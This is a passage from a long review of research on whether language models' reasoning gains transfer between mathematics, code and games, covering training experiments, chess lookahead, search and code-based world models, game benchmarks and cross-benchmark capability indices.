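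The models seem to be limited mainly by their ability to learn the method. Models trained directly on problems of six or more steps never did better than guessing, yet some trained on shorter problems could solve a share of problems with up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues cite work by Saparov and colleagues, whose small networks handled at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long problems. When the models could write out their reasoning, they learned to solve 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

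Following a chain of seven links is much easier than searching seven plies ahead in chess, because the model never has to consider an opponent's choice or evaluate a position. Some evidence suggests that networks also represent alternatives. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) examined path-finding problems with more than one correct route. In short problems, a model's activations contained 7.6 times as much information about a correct route it didn't take as about an unrelated decoy. In long problems, the ratio was only 1.45.

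*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* roughly estimates the short planning horizon in written reasoning. For the next two tokens, a probe's five best guesses included the right token more than half the time, but predictions further ahead were reliable only in tasks with a regular pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that models may have to write down any complex plan. But they could not train GPT-5.4 on their task, so its limit after training could be higher than seven steps.

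## Training experiments: does practice on mathematics, code or games carry over?

Training experiments are the most direct test of transfer. Researchers train copies of one model on different kinds of task, then test them all on tasks that none of them practised. Because the copies start out identical and the researchers assign the training, the results cannot be due to differences between commercial models or to the selection effect in studies of chess players.

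A model can score higher after training without reasoning better. Suppose a grading program accepts an answer only if it is between two particular markers, and the model often omits them. Almost any training that rewards the markers will raise its scores on every test that uses them, whether the model practised algebra or Snake. Learning to finish before the token limit has a similar effect. Researchers can detect such general gains by comparing copies of the model trained on different tasks with each other, as well as with the original. If copies trained on mathematics, code and games all improve equally on a new test, what they practised probably mattered little.

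### From mathematics and code to other subjects

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) first compared 18 published models with the versions their developers had started from. On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on the subjects a model was trained on and lowered it by 3.2 points on other subjects. But eight of the 18 models got worse at the subjects they were trained on, and one model trained on code gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 elsewhere. The developers had used different data and methods, so these comparisons are weak evidence of what caused the changes.

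The researchers therefore ran their own experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one in mathematics, one in coding, and one in subjects that depend more on background knowledge. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and also improved at coding. But it got worse at questions about law, finance and medicine, so its average outside mathematics fell by 1.8 points. Training on code improved mathematics less than training on mathematics improved coding.

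Hu and colleagues suggest that skills carry over between mathematics and coding because both proceed by definite steps under fixed rules. Board games do too, so mathematics training should help with them if this explanation is right, but the study included no games. The results also depended on the starting model. The same mathematics training improved a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points outside it. The researchers stress that the gap between these two changes was about five points for both models, but the other model got worse outside mathematics.

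*Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports the same imbalance in models trained to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Practice at picking mathematics solutions made the models better at picking programs, but practice at picking programs helped little with mathematics. The training also improved the choice of programs less than the choice of mathematics solutions. The paper attributes this partly to a less reliable reward for code, since a program with a bug can pass a short list of tests. If the models learned less from practice with programs, they may also have had less to carry over to mathematics.

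In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) found almost no transfer from mathematics, even to code. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and repeated each set-up three times. The models improved on mathematics tests they had not practised, but their coding and science scores hardly changed. Some larger models, especially those with 14 billion parameters, did worse on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out, for example, which house the British plumber lives in. The test had only 200 puzzles, so small changes in the score mean little.

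In contrast, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found that training on mathematics helped models solve puzzles. They used two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5: a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruct model, which has also learned to follow instructions. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems raised the base model's average puzzle score from 9.1% to 24.1% and the instruct model's from 20.8% to 27.3%.

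Half of the average came from Zebra puzzles and half from knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies. Suppose Ann says "Bob and I are both liars". If she were truthful, she would be a liar, which is a contradiction. So she is lying, and Bob must be truthful for her statement to be false. Following an assumption until it fails is close to lookahead, although there is no opponent.

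| Starting model | Trained on | Knights and knaves | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Nothing further | 17.9% | 0.3% |
| Base | Mathematics | 26.7% | 21.5% |
| Base | Code | 13.9% | 31.2% |
| Instruct | Nothing further | 10.1% | 31.5% |
| Instruct | Mathematics | 25.0% | 29.7% |
| Instruct | Code | 17.6% | 32.1% |

The base model's large gain on Zebra puzzles is poor evidence of transfer. Training on code raised the score even more than training on mathematics, and the instruct model scored just as well with no further training. The base model could probably solve many of these puzzles already but didn't give its answers in a form the grader accepted. Mathematics training slightly lowered the instruct model's Zebra score, and Tan and colleagues also found declines in some of their larger models. The two studies' results therefore differ much less than their conclusions do.

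Knights-and-knaves puzzles provide better evidence that training on mathematics helps. The instruct model gained 15 points after training on mathematics, but only 7 after training on code. Some of the improvement may also come from answering in the right format, since the instruct model started below the base model. Li and colleagues found that scores fell sharply when the prompt's layout differed between training and testing.

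The layout could also explain why the studies disagree about code. After mathematics training, the base model's score in this study rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on HumanEval but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on MBPP. Both are sets of short programming problems, so a real change in programming ability should have moved both scores in the same direction. The MBPP prompts included three worked examples, while the HumanEval prompts had none.

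### From games to mathematics

Practice at puzzles can help with mathematics. When Li and colleagues trained the base model only on knights and knaves puzzles, its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 56.4% to 68.4%. Training on mathematics raised it to 76.0%. Training on code lowered it to 50.8%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement from puzzles, although the researchers say the code-trained model often wrote its answers in the wrong format.

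In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used two simple games to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that accepts images. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10-by-10 board and die if they hit the edge or a snake. In Rotation, the model sees two views of an object and decides whether it has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. After training on both games, the model's average score on three tests of mathematics problems with pictures rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. When other researchers trained the same starting model on mathematics, it scored 50.1%.

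The trained model also did better at Atari video games it had never practised. Its total score over seven games rose from 1,253 points to 2,251, but most of the increase, 700 points, came from Ms. Pac-Man. Scores rose in five games, stayed the same in one and fell in one, so the total makes the improvement look larger and more general than it was.

The researchers also varied the Snake training to find out what caused the gain. The model averaged 49.4% in mathematics with normal rewards, but 47.5%, about the same as before training, when they rewarded randomly chosen moves. In that second case, the model still earned a small reward for answering in the right format, so practice with the format alone can't explain the gain. Supervised training, which teaches a model to reproduce the answers in its examples, lowered the average to 38.0%.

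But the model may not have learned much mathematics from the game itself. The prompts included advice on how to think, such as calculating the distance to each apple from its coordinates. Without that advice, the average was 48.0%, only 0.3 points above the original model's. This version of Snake also required little lookahead. The model had to name the move that headed for the nearest apple without dying and the move that lost the game immediately, and a player can find both without looking beyond the next move.

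Games with an opponent could teach a model to work through alternatives. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models by having them play competitive games against themselves. It reports that case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the reasoning about games and 71% of the reasoning about mathematics, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% and 28%. Considering an opponent's possible replies one at a time is part of lookahead, and a proof that splits into cases has a similar structure. However, these percentages show transfer only if the models used such methods less often in mathematics before they played the games.

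### From mathematics to games

In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) measured transfer from mathematics to games, the direction that matters most here. Reasoning Gym is a collection of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers, grouped into categories such as algebra, logic and games. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on one category at a time and tested them on others, with three runs for each comparison.

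| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Arithmetic | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Algebra | Algorithms | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Algebra | Games | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| Logic | Graphs | 19.8% | 28.9% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Games | Geometry | 0.8% | 6.8% |

Training on algebra added 17 points in arithmetic but less than one point in games, and training on logic lowered the games score by less than a point. Both changes in the games score are small enough that they could easily be due to chance. Stojanovski and colleagues give no games result for the copy trained on algorithms, which would have been the most interesting one to test because it gained 29 points in algebra and 22 in geometry.

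The copy trained on games gained 22 points in algebra, which the researchers take as a sign that skill at satisfying constraints carries over. But the copy hardly learned to play. Its reward stopped rising early in training, and in a related experiment, training on some of the games raised the score on another game only from 0% to 3.3%. Much of the gain in algebra therefore probably came from general habits, such as writing the answer in the expected form, rather than from skill learned in the games.

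The same weakness limits what we can conclude from the algebra result. Even practice on other games barely improved this model's play, so the games may have been too hard for it to benefit from any training. A model that could already solve half of them might have gained more from algebra.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, used a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, to compare training on games, mathematics and code. GlyphBench contains more than 360 games that show the player a grid of text symbols, including mazes, arcade games and dungeon exploration. One copy of the model trained on 100 of these games, another on 100 difficult mathematics problems and a third on 100 coding problems, all with the same learning method and learning rate. Each copy then attempted each of 3,100 Reasoning Gym problems three times, with up to 32,000 tokens per answer.

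| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Code | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

The researchers conclude that reasoning gains from games can carry over better than those from mathematics or code. The lead over code is clear in these results, but the lead over mathematics is only 1.2 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.0). That interval covers only the uncertainty from testing on a limited set of problems. They trained each copy once, and a second run on the same data could have changed the order. The copy trained on mathematics did best with a limit of 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. At the longest limit, it also solved slightly more problems at least once in three attempts, 74.7% against 74.2%.

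Much of the improvement may come from finishing more answers within the 32,000-token limit. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 22.6% before training to 6.5% after training on games, and the average answer shortened from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. If slightly less than half of the extra finished answers were correct, they would account for the entire gain of 7.4 points. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that training on mathematics and code also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so this alone can't explain the differences between the three copies. It could still explain most of the gain they share.

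Results on other tests fit this explanation, since training on games did not clearly help with difficult mathematics or coding. On recent mathematics competitions, where the model could write up to 65,500 tokens, its score was 78.6% before the training and 78.4% after. On real software problems, one score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% and another rose from 8.0% to 8.9%, but neither change was statistically significant.

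Eight of the 31 kinds of Reasoning Gym problem in this comparison are games, and the copy trained on games did best on them. With a 16,000-token limit, it scored 60.1% on them, up from 47.9% before training. The written results don't include the gain in games for the copy trained on mathematics. We can't work it out from that copy's overall gain of 6.3 points, because an average gain of 8.4 points on the other 23 kinds of problem would produce the same overall gain with no improvement in games.

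Some evidence suggests that training on one game can improve performance on others. Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite an earlier study, lmgame-Bench, in which training on either Sokoban or Tetris improved performance on other games and on planning problems. In their own experiment, they tested the trained model on new versions of the 100 games it had practised and left other games for later work.

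None of the training studies described here shows that practice at mathematics or code improves lookahead in games. Reasoning Gym and GlyphBench include this comparison, but a model gives a single answer to each Reasoning Gym problem, so no opponent can respond to its moves. A better test could use the four-in-a-row game for which van Opheusden and colleagues developed their measure of planning depth. Researchers could train one copy of a model on mathematics, one on code and one on a task that needs only short, correctly formatted answers. If the mathematics copy won more games and searched more plies ahead than the others, that would be good evidence that lookahead had carried over. If it won more games at the same depth, it probably learned something else, such as reading the board more carefully.

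### Training on chess

If a model can't learn lookahead by practising a game, it is unlikely to learn it for that game from mathematics. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. The models received a list of the legal moves and had to reason before choosing one.

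The researchers compared two kinds of reward. The simple reward was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The detailed reward was the probability of winning after the move, as estimated by the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues had trained. The learning method compares several attempts at the same position and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a position where every attempt scores 0. Under the simple reward, a model that finds the best move 2% of the time will score 0 on all of eight attempts about 85% of the time (0.98⁸). With the detailed reward, it can still learn that one bad move was better than another.

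Two of the models learned almost nothing from the simple reward. Detailed rewards usually worked better, but every model levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of the puzzles. Hwang and colleagues note that models with an Elo rating of 1800 solve 66.5%. The researchers then gave two of the models 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 before reinforcement learning. These two wrote much fuller analyses but reached a similar limit, and one of them did worse than before.

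They suspect that the models lacked basic knowledge of chess, which reinforcement learning could not supply. As evidence, they gave the original models a position and up to five moves, and asked for the resulting position in FEN. No model answered correctly. When choosing the better of two moves, the instruct models were right 52% to 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The board-tracking test counted an answer as wrong if even one character was wrong, so a model could place nearly every piece correctly and still score zero. But even one such mistake can spoil lookahead, so these models may have failed at chess because they could not update the board, even if they could compare the consequences of moves well. Larger models seem to have less trouble with this, since GPT-5 answered 97% of Wen and colleagues' questions about the rules and the board.

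*Reasoning Through Chess* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) took the opposite approach and taught the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model a lot of chess before starting reinforcement learning. The best version first trained on 120 million tokens, mostly of chess material. After reinforcement learning, it beat GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 17 times as many parameters, on several of the study's chess tests. This supports the view that reinforcement learning works better when a model already knows the subject. The tests were different from the puzzles used by Hwang and colleagues, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

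The researchers also compared two kinds of chess training data. They trained one copy of the model to name the best move immediately, and another to write out the best line of play, four to six plies long, followed by how much that line would change the evaluation. After reinforcement learning, both copies reached similar strength.

The copy trained on single moves kept improving, but its written analysis often didn't support the move it chose. Training was more stable for the copy trained on whole lines, and its moves mostly followed from its analysis. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that predicting whole lines taught the second copy how positions change and how good they are, while the first may have been justifying a move it had already chosen.

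The two copies were similarly strong, which makes it doubtful that the written lines were responsible for the good moves. If they had been, the copy whose reasoning didn't match its moves should have played noticeably worse. GPT-OSS-120B judged whether the reasoning and the move agreed, but they can also agree when a model picks a move first and then writes a line to fit it. Deleting parts of the reasoning, as Chen and colleagues did, would help test whether the moves depend on it. If deleting the later plies changed the moves of the copy trained on whole lines more than it changed the other copy's, that would show that the training had taught it to use its lookahead.

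The method also might not help much with positions unlike those in the training data. In full games, the best version played poorly against o3. The researchers suspect this was because they had trained it mainly on positions from the middle and end of the game. They also tried training on examples that spelled out an alpha-beta search in words, but these helped less than ordinary written answers from another model.

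### Small models and unpublished training

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far less capable than the ones that prove theorems. The results could understate transfer in leading models, because a small model might learn to compare consequences from mathematics but still play chess badly if it loses track of the board. They could also overstate it, because small models can improve by learning to format their answers and finish them in time, which leading models already do.

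Tan and colleagues trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones showed no more transfer than the smaller ones. But they limited answers to 4,096 tokens, while GPT-5 used an average of 17,000 tokens on random positions in the chess experiments by Pleiss and colleagues. If a model needs longer reasoning to apply skills from mathematics to an unfamiliar game, the experiment by Tan and colleagues could not have detected that transfer.

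Nearly all the experiments also started from Qwen models, and Hu and colleagues found that a Llama model responded differently to the same training. The copies in GlyphBench practised on only 100 mathematics or coding problems, while developers may use far more, from many subjects at once. Practice on such a mixture could teach more general skills, but experiments with single subjects can't show whether it does.

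The leading laboratories don't publish their training mixtures, so outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's success in games comes from practice at games. A laboratory could test whether training on mathematics improves play by removing the games from its usual mixture, training one copy of a model with the mathematics and another without it, and comparing how well they play.

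## Adding search, an engine or code to a language model

Adding a search program should help a model a great deal if it plays badly because it doesn't look ahead. Search will help much less if the model misreads or misjudges positions, because it will make the same mistakes in every line it examines. Researchers have tried adding search, a chess network and the ability to run code, and the results help show what the models lacked. These results also matter outside games, since many deployed agents can write and run programs.

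### A search program around the model

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues added search to a 2.7-billion-parameter model built like Google's Gemini. They trained it only on text records of chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex (a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board), so it can't hold a conversation. Given a position, it lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each. It can also write out the position that follows a move.

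In what they call external search, the model works with a separate program that runs a Monte Carlo tree search. This kind of search builds its tree gradually and spends most of its effort on promising lines:

1. The model lists the moves in the current position and estimates their values.
2. The program follows a line of moves, favouring those that look good or that it has seldom tried, until it reaches a position it hasn't examined.
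3. The model writes out this position and estimates the value of each move there.
4. The program takes the best of these values and uses it to update the values of the moves that led to the position.

Steps 2 to 4 make up one simulation. After a set number of simulations, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

The model's initial ratings of the moves largely determine where the program searches. The five highest-rated moves share 95% of the initial weight, and the other 5% is spread evenly over all the legal moves. With 30 legal moves, a move outside the top five starts with a weight of 0.17%. The model's role resembles that of recognition in Chase and Simon's account of human players, which is to suggest the moves to search.

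The table gives the gain in Elo points over the same model without search, and the average time per move.

| Simulations | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68 | 99 | 244 | 171 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 175 | 154 | 330 | 289 | 1.9 minutes |
| 500 | 225 | 228 | 347 | 335 | 3.1 minutes |
| 1,000 | 266 | 283 | 401 | Not reported | 6.3 minutes |
| 2,000 | 340 | 324 | Not reported | Not reported | 12.2 minutes |

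A gain of 340 rating points means the model with search should score about 88 points in 100 games against the model without it. Between 100 and 2,000 simulations in chess, each doubling of the simulations adds about 63 rating points but takes roughly twice as long. On a scale set by chess engines, the model's rating rises from 2923 to 3209, but Schultz and colleagues warn that the higher figure is inexact because the scale comes from fast games.

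The gains from search in Connect Four and Hex are probably somewhat overstated, because the version without search used a cruder method of choosing moves. That method made the model 50 points weaker in chess and 65 points weaker in Chess960. In Hex, a game engine also supplied the rules.

In chess, the model's judgement of positions is worth far more than a small search without it, but in Connect Four the two are worth almost the same. The researchers also tested a basic search that used only the rules and scored positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. With the cruder method and no search, the trained model was 1,317 points stronger than this program in chess but only 98 points stronger in Connect Four.

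The search also depends on the model keeping track of the board. On randomly generated chess positions, this model wrote the next position correctly 99.6% of the time, so it would still have the right board after six plies about 98% of the time. The small models that Hwang and colleagues trained on chess puzzles could not update the board at all, so a search that relied on them to apply the rules would have examined impossible positions.

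### A search in the model's own writing

In internal search, the model writes out the search tree without an outside program. Schultz and colleagues converted minimax trees into text and trained the model to produce such text for a requested depth and number of moves. In one example, the model first ranks a move to d6 highest, then searches its top three moves one step deeper and switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move. The tree had the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. In tests with trees up to four moves wide and two levels deep, the model played better when it used more tokens for the search.

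Chen and colleagues suggested that models may choose short-sighted moves in four-in-a-row because a network can't carry values back through a long text. A network can evidently learn to do this for small trees, at least when the text has a fixed order and gives a value for each move. Ordinary reasoning traces have neither feature, so carrying values back may still be hard there. But the example suggests that the problem is at least partly due to training.

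### A chess network inside the model

Princeton's Queen model uses expert judgement of chess positions instead of a search. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) describe it in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They connected a general-purpose language model with 3 billion parameters to a network from Leela Chess Zero, adding layers that let the language model use the chess network's activations as it writes.

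The researchers first trained only these connections and some new tokens for pieces and squares, using questions about the board, such as which pieces could give check or what the board would look like after up to eight further moves. They then trained the model on about 8,400 explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought it to a rating of 1782.

Seven rounds of further training raised Queen's rating to 2697, just below the median grandmaster's 2730 on Lichess. In each round, Queen named three promising moves in a position and analysed the position after each one. Another language model combined the three analyses into a single explanation, and Stockfish helped filter out bad examples. Queen then trained on the remaining explanations. This taught it to include in its first answer what it had previously found only by looking one move further ahead. Queen runs no search program when it plays.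 Each rating comes from only 32 games, which may be why the rating dropped by 105 points in one round.

Novaknown's comparison of ratings, 2697 with the chess network and 514 without it, is misleading because the two come from different stages of training. Bhaskar and colleagues removed the network from the first version, which was rated 1782, and did not repeat the test on the final Queen because the later training is expensive. Their scale also appears to go no lower than 514, since another model that lost all 32 games received the same rating. The first version also got 514 when it kept the network but skipped the training on board questions, so the language model needed both the network and training in how to read it.

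Queen's playing strength comes mostly from the chess network, which plays better alone, and the language model contributes the explanations. Queen chose a different move from the network in 53.8% of 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. The researchers take this as a sign that Queen doesn't simply copy the network's choice, but a model that read the network imprecisely would also often disagree with it in such positions.

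Queen's predicted lines suggest that it recognises good moves better than it works out their consequences. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, its first move was sound 91.6% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its whole line was sound 68.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% for Gemini, so a large advantage in choosing moves can come with little advantage in predicting what follows. When the first move was sound, Queen's line contained a later mistake about 25% of the time and Gemini's about 19%. This doesn't show that Queen looks ahead less well than Gemini, because Queen may have written longer lines or found the first move in harder puzzles.

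### Writing the game as a program

A general-purpose model can also write the rules of a game as code, which a search algorithm can then use to look ahead. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of five random games. Gemini wrote a Python program that determines which moves are legal, what follows each move and who has won. The researchers tested the program against the records and had Gemini correct the errors. A Monte Carlo tree search then used the program to run 1,000 simulations before each move.

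The researchers compared this system with Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The system with code won more often in all five games without hidden information, including two that the researchers had invented. It also played about as well as the same search using the games' real rules. In most of the games, the search evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end, so Gemini supplied only the rules. Adding search was therefore enough for a large improvement, though some of it may come from avoiding invalid moves, since a player who failed to give a valid move in time lost the game.

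The system beat or matched Gemini in nine of ten games. The ten included games with hidden cards or other private information. The system had trouble with the rules of gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring procedure. After 500 calls to Gemini, the program still got more than a fifth of its predictions about new games wrong. The system still beat Gemini at gin rummy because Gemini played it very badly.

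A program can also pass every test and still be wrong about something important. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, used a board game with a rule that decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. If a rule comes up in a random game with probability r, the chance that N test games all miss it is

(1 − r)^N.

If a rule comes up in 2.5% of games, there is about a 60% chance that 20 test games will all miss it. A program that lacked such a rule passed its tests and was right about more than 98% of the positions the search visited. But a player that searched with this program scored 40.4% against one with the correct rules, compared with 49.5% when both had the correct rules. GPT-5.4 models didn't add the missing rule when shown more examples, although they could write it correctly when told what it was.

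### Working out the rules and then searching

ARC-AGI-3 is harder in this respect because an agent has to infer the rules before it can write them down. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a Python model of each game. The agent checks this model against all its observations, simplifies it, and uses it to plan before acting.

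Other agents have done this without being told to build a simulator. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that logs every action and its result, and the agent can examine the log with code. In one game, where the player moves two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 wrote a simulator and a breadth-first search, which examines every position reachable in one action, then every new position reachable in two, and so on. The search found routes of more than 50 actions.

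Such a search is easy for a computer but almost impossible to write out in words. With four possible actions at each step, there are about 10^30 sequences of 50 actions. But if the maze has 100 squares, the two blocks can occupy at most 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations of squares, so a program that skips combinations it has already examined needs to examine at most 10,000.

GPT-5.5 scored 100% on this game in all five runs. The same agent without the log scored 34.2%, even though it could also run Python. The agent therefore needed a reliable record from which to work out the rules, as well as the ability to write a search. In a separate test across the 25 public games, an agent that could only read and search the log scored 27.2%, and giving it Python raised this to 38.3%. Some of that gain probably came from analysing the log more thoroughly, so the gain from search alone was probably smaller.

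GPT-6 Astra wrote sets of tools in this harness. In a maze game, ARC Prize observed it build a route finder, then add separate programs for combat and moving guards. Another program compared predictions with what happened. The organisers caution that these runs measure the model and its tools together, and that the people they tested could not run code. Astra also scored up to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without writing programs, so it probably didn't need them for most of these games, and they are better evidence of how it would approach a harder problem.

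### StarCraft and the limits of simulation

StarCraft is much harder to search because it is a real-time strategy game in which both sides command many units at once and see only part of the map. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives models one hour to write a C++ program that plays it. They start with a program that only gathers resources, a combat simulator and a tool for analysing maps. They can run practice games and read what happened.

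GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs, but they won only 7% of their games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest programs written by people. The time limit explains some of the gap, as McPheeters acknowledges. But the benchmark makes the task easier than a real tournament by using only three small maps.

The models that practised most against strong opponents generally scored highest. Astra started playing strong opponents early in the hour, while its program was still losing to them. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception. It practised almost entirely against weaker programs but scored about as well as the third-placed model. With only nine models, the pattern doesn't prove that harder practice caused the better results.

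These results are weak evidence about how far ahead the models can look, because the task also tests programming, knowledge of StarCraft and use of time. They do show that a simulator doesn't always make up for limited lookahead. A model can run complete practice games, but it can't search through all the ways a battle might go, the way GPT-5.5 searched the maze. It has to decide in advance how its program should respond to situations it may not have seen.

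Poor lookahead in a model's own reasoning therefore matters less when the model can write an accurate simulator, recognise a good outcome and run enough simulations to find one. An agent that has to change a database can often test the change on a copy first. It can't rehearse a negotiation so reliably, because a simulated negotiator will give only the kinds of reply that the model wrote into the simulation.

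## What scores across many benchmarks say about a general ability

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the tasks have little in common. Epoch AI compared how models rank on different benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks from different fields as within the same field. A single general ability would explain this. If lookahead were part of that ability, progress in mathematics should come with progress in games. But scores can also rise together for reasons other than transfer.

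### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) starts from the assumption that one number describes how capable a model is. Epoch AI compares this number to a chess player's Elo rating. Each benchmark also gets a difficulty on the same scale, much as chess websites rate their puzzles. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

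expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Plotted against capability, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat for models that are far too weak or far too strong for the benchmark. The slope determines how quickly the score rises in between.

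Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI refits everything when new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if that model has taken no new tests.

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a forerunner of ARC-AGI-3, has a slope of 0.21, though both have a difficulty of 145.4.

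| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 155 | 68% | 88% |

Suppose a model with an ECI of 155 scores only 50% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI. Its residual, the actual score minus the expected score, is −18 percentage points on WeirdML and −38 on ARC-AGI. But both scores are what a model with an ECI of 145.4 would be expected to get, so the shortfall on the index is the same for both, nearly ten points. Residuals in percentage points therefore can't be compared between benchmarks without accounting for the slopes.

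A model can fall below its expected score because it lacks an ability the benchmark requires, because it had less training on similar tasks, or because the harness doesn't suit it. A model can also score low by chance. Epoch AI's Chess Puzzles has 100 positions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

The residuals show which models are unusually good or bad at a game, given how they do on everything else, so they also can't show that language models in general are bad at games. If every model plays a game badly, the fit gives that game a high difficulty, and the models scatter around the expected curve as usual.

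### The pace since the first reasoning models

The highest score among reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first such models in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year among other models. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the record for reasoning models went from 136.6 for o1-mini to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The record for other models went from 126.2 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

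These trends mostly cover different periods, so the difference between them doesn't measure only the effect of reasoning. By 2026, developers also had more computing power and better data, which contributed only to the faster trend.

The rise is also weak evidence of progress in games, since the index could have risen almost as quickly without it. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, and only a handful involve playing games, including Chess Puzzles, EBR-bench and Balrog, a collection of text and video games. Many more test coding, mathematics or knowledge.

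Epoch AI also calculates separate values for some fields. A Math-ECI of 160 means that a model does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. In Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the figures from around Astra's launch in September 2026 are as follows:

| Model | General ECI | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
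| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Not given | 167 |

Astra's mathematics value was a record, but Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering. Astra's values in the two fields differed by six points, or about five months of progress at the recent pace. Some of that difference could be noise. In the September data, the 90% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 158.7 to 164.4, and Sol's value was 161 there but 162 in Lee's comparison. Still, if a model's values in mathematics and software engineering can differ by this much, there is no reason to expect its progress in games to match its progress in either field exactly.

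### How much one factor explains

The ECI assumes a single ability, and factor analysis tests how well that assumption fits. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that the method treats benchmarks as exam questions and models as students, and separates the variation in scores that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the total variation as possible. If one factor or component captures most of the variation, a single number summarises the models well.

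Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, counting a model at two effort settings as two configurations. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. When Zhu compared the factors with those from random data of the same size, only the first was larger than chance would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar share, 75%, for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Both studies used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so the second result is only partly independent of the first.

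A dominant first factor doesn't rule out smaller ones. Zhu also tried to predict scores on each benchmark from the other eleven, using either one factor or three. With the best-fitting methods, three factors predicted scores better, but the improvement was only about 4% of the variance in scores. With another family of methods, one factor did better. Zhu's benchmarks covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, professional work and similar tasks, but no games, so a strong general factor among them can't show whether chess depends on that factor.

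Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a more varied set of benchmarks, including vision, computer use and games, and found that the first component explained only about half of the variance. The analysis estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the scores look more alike than they were.

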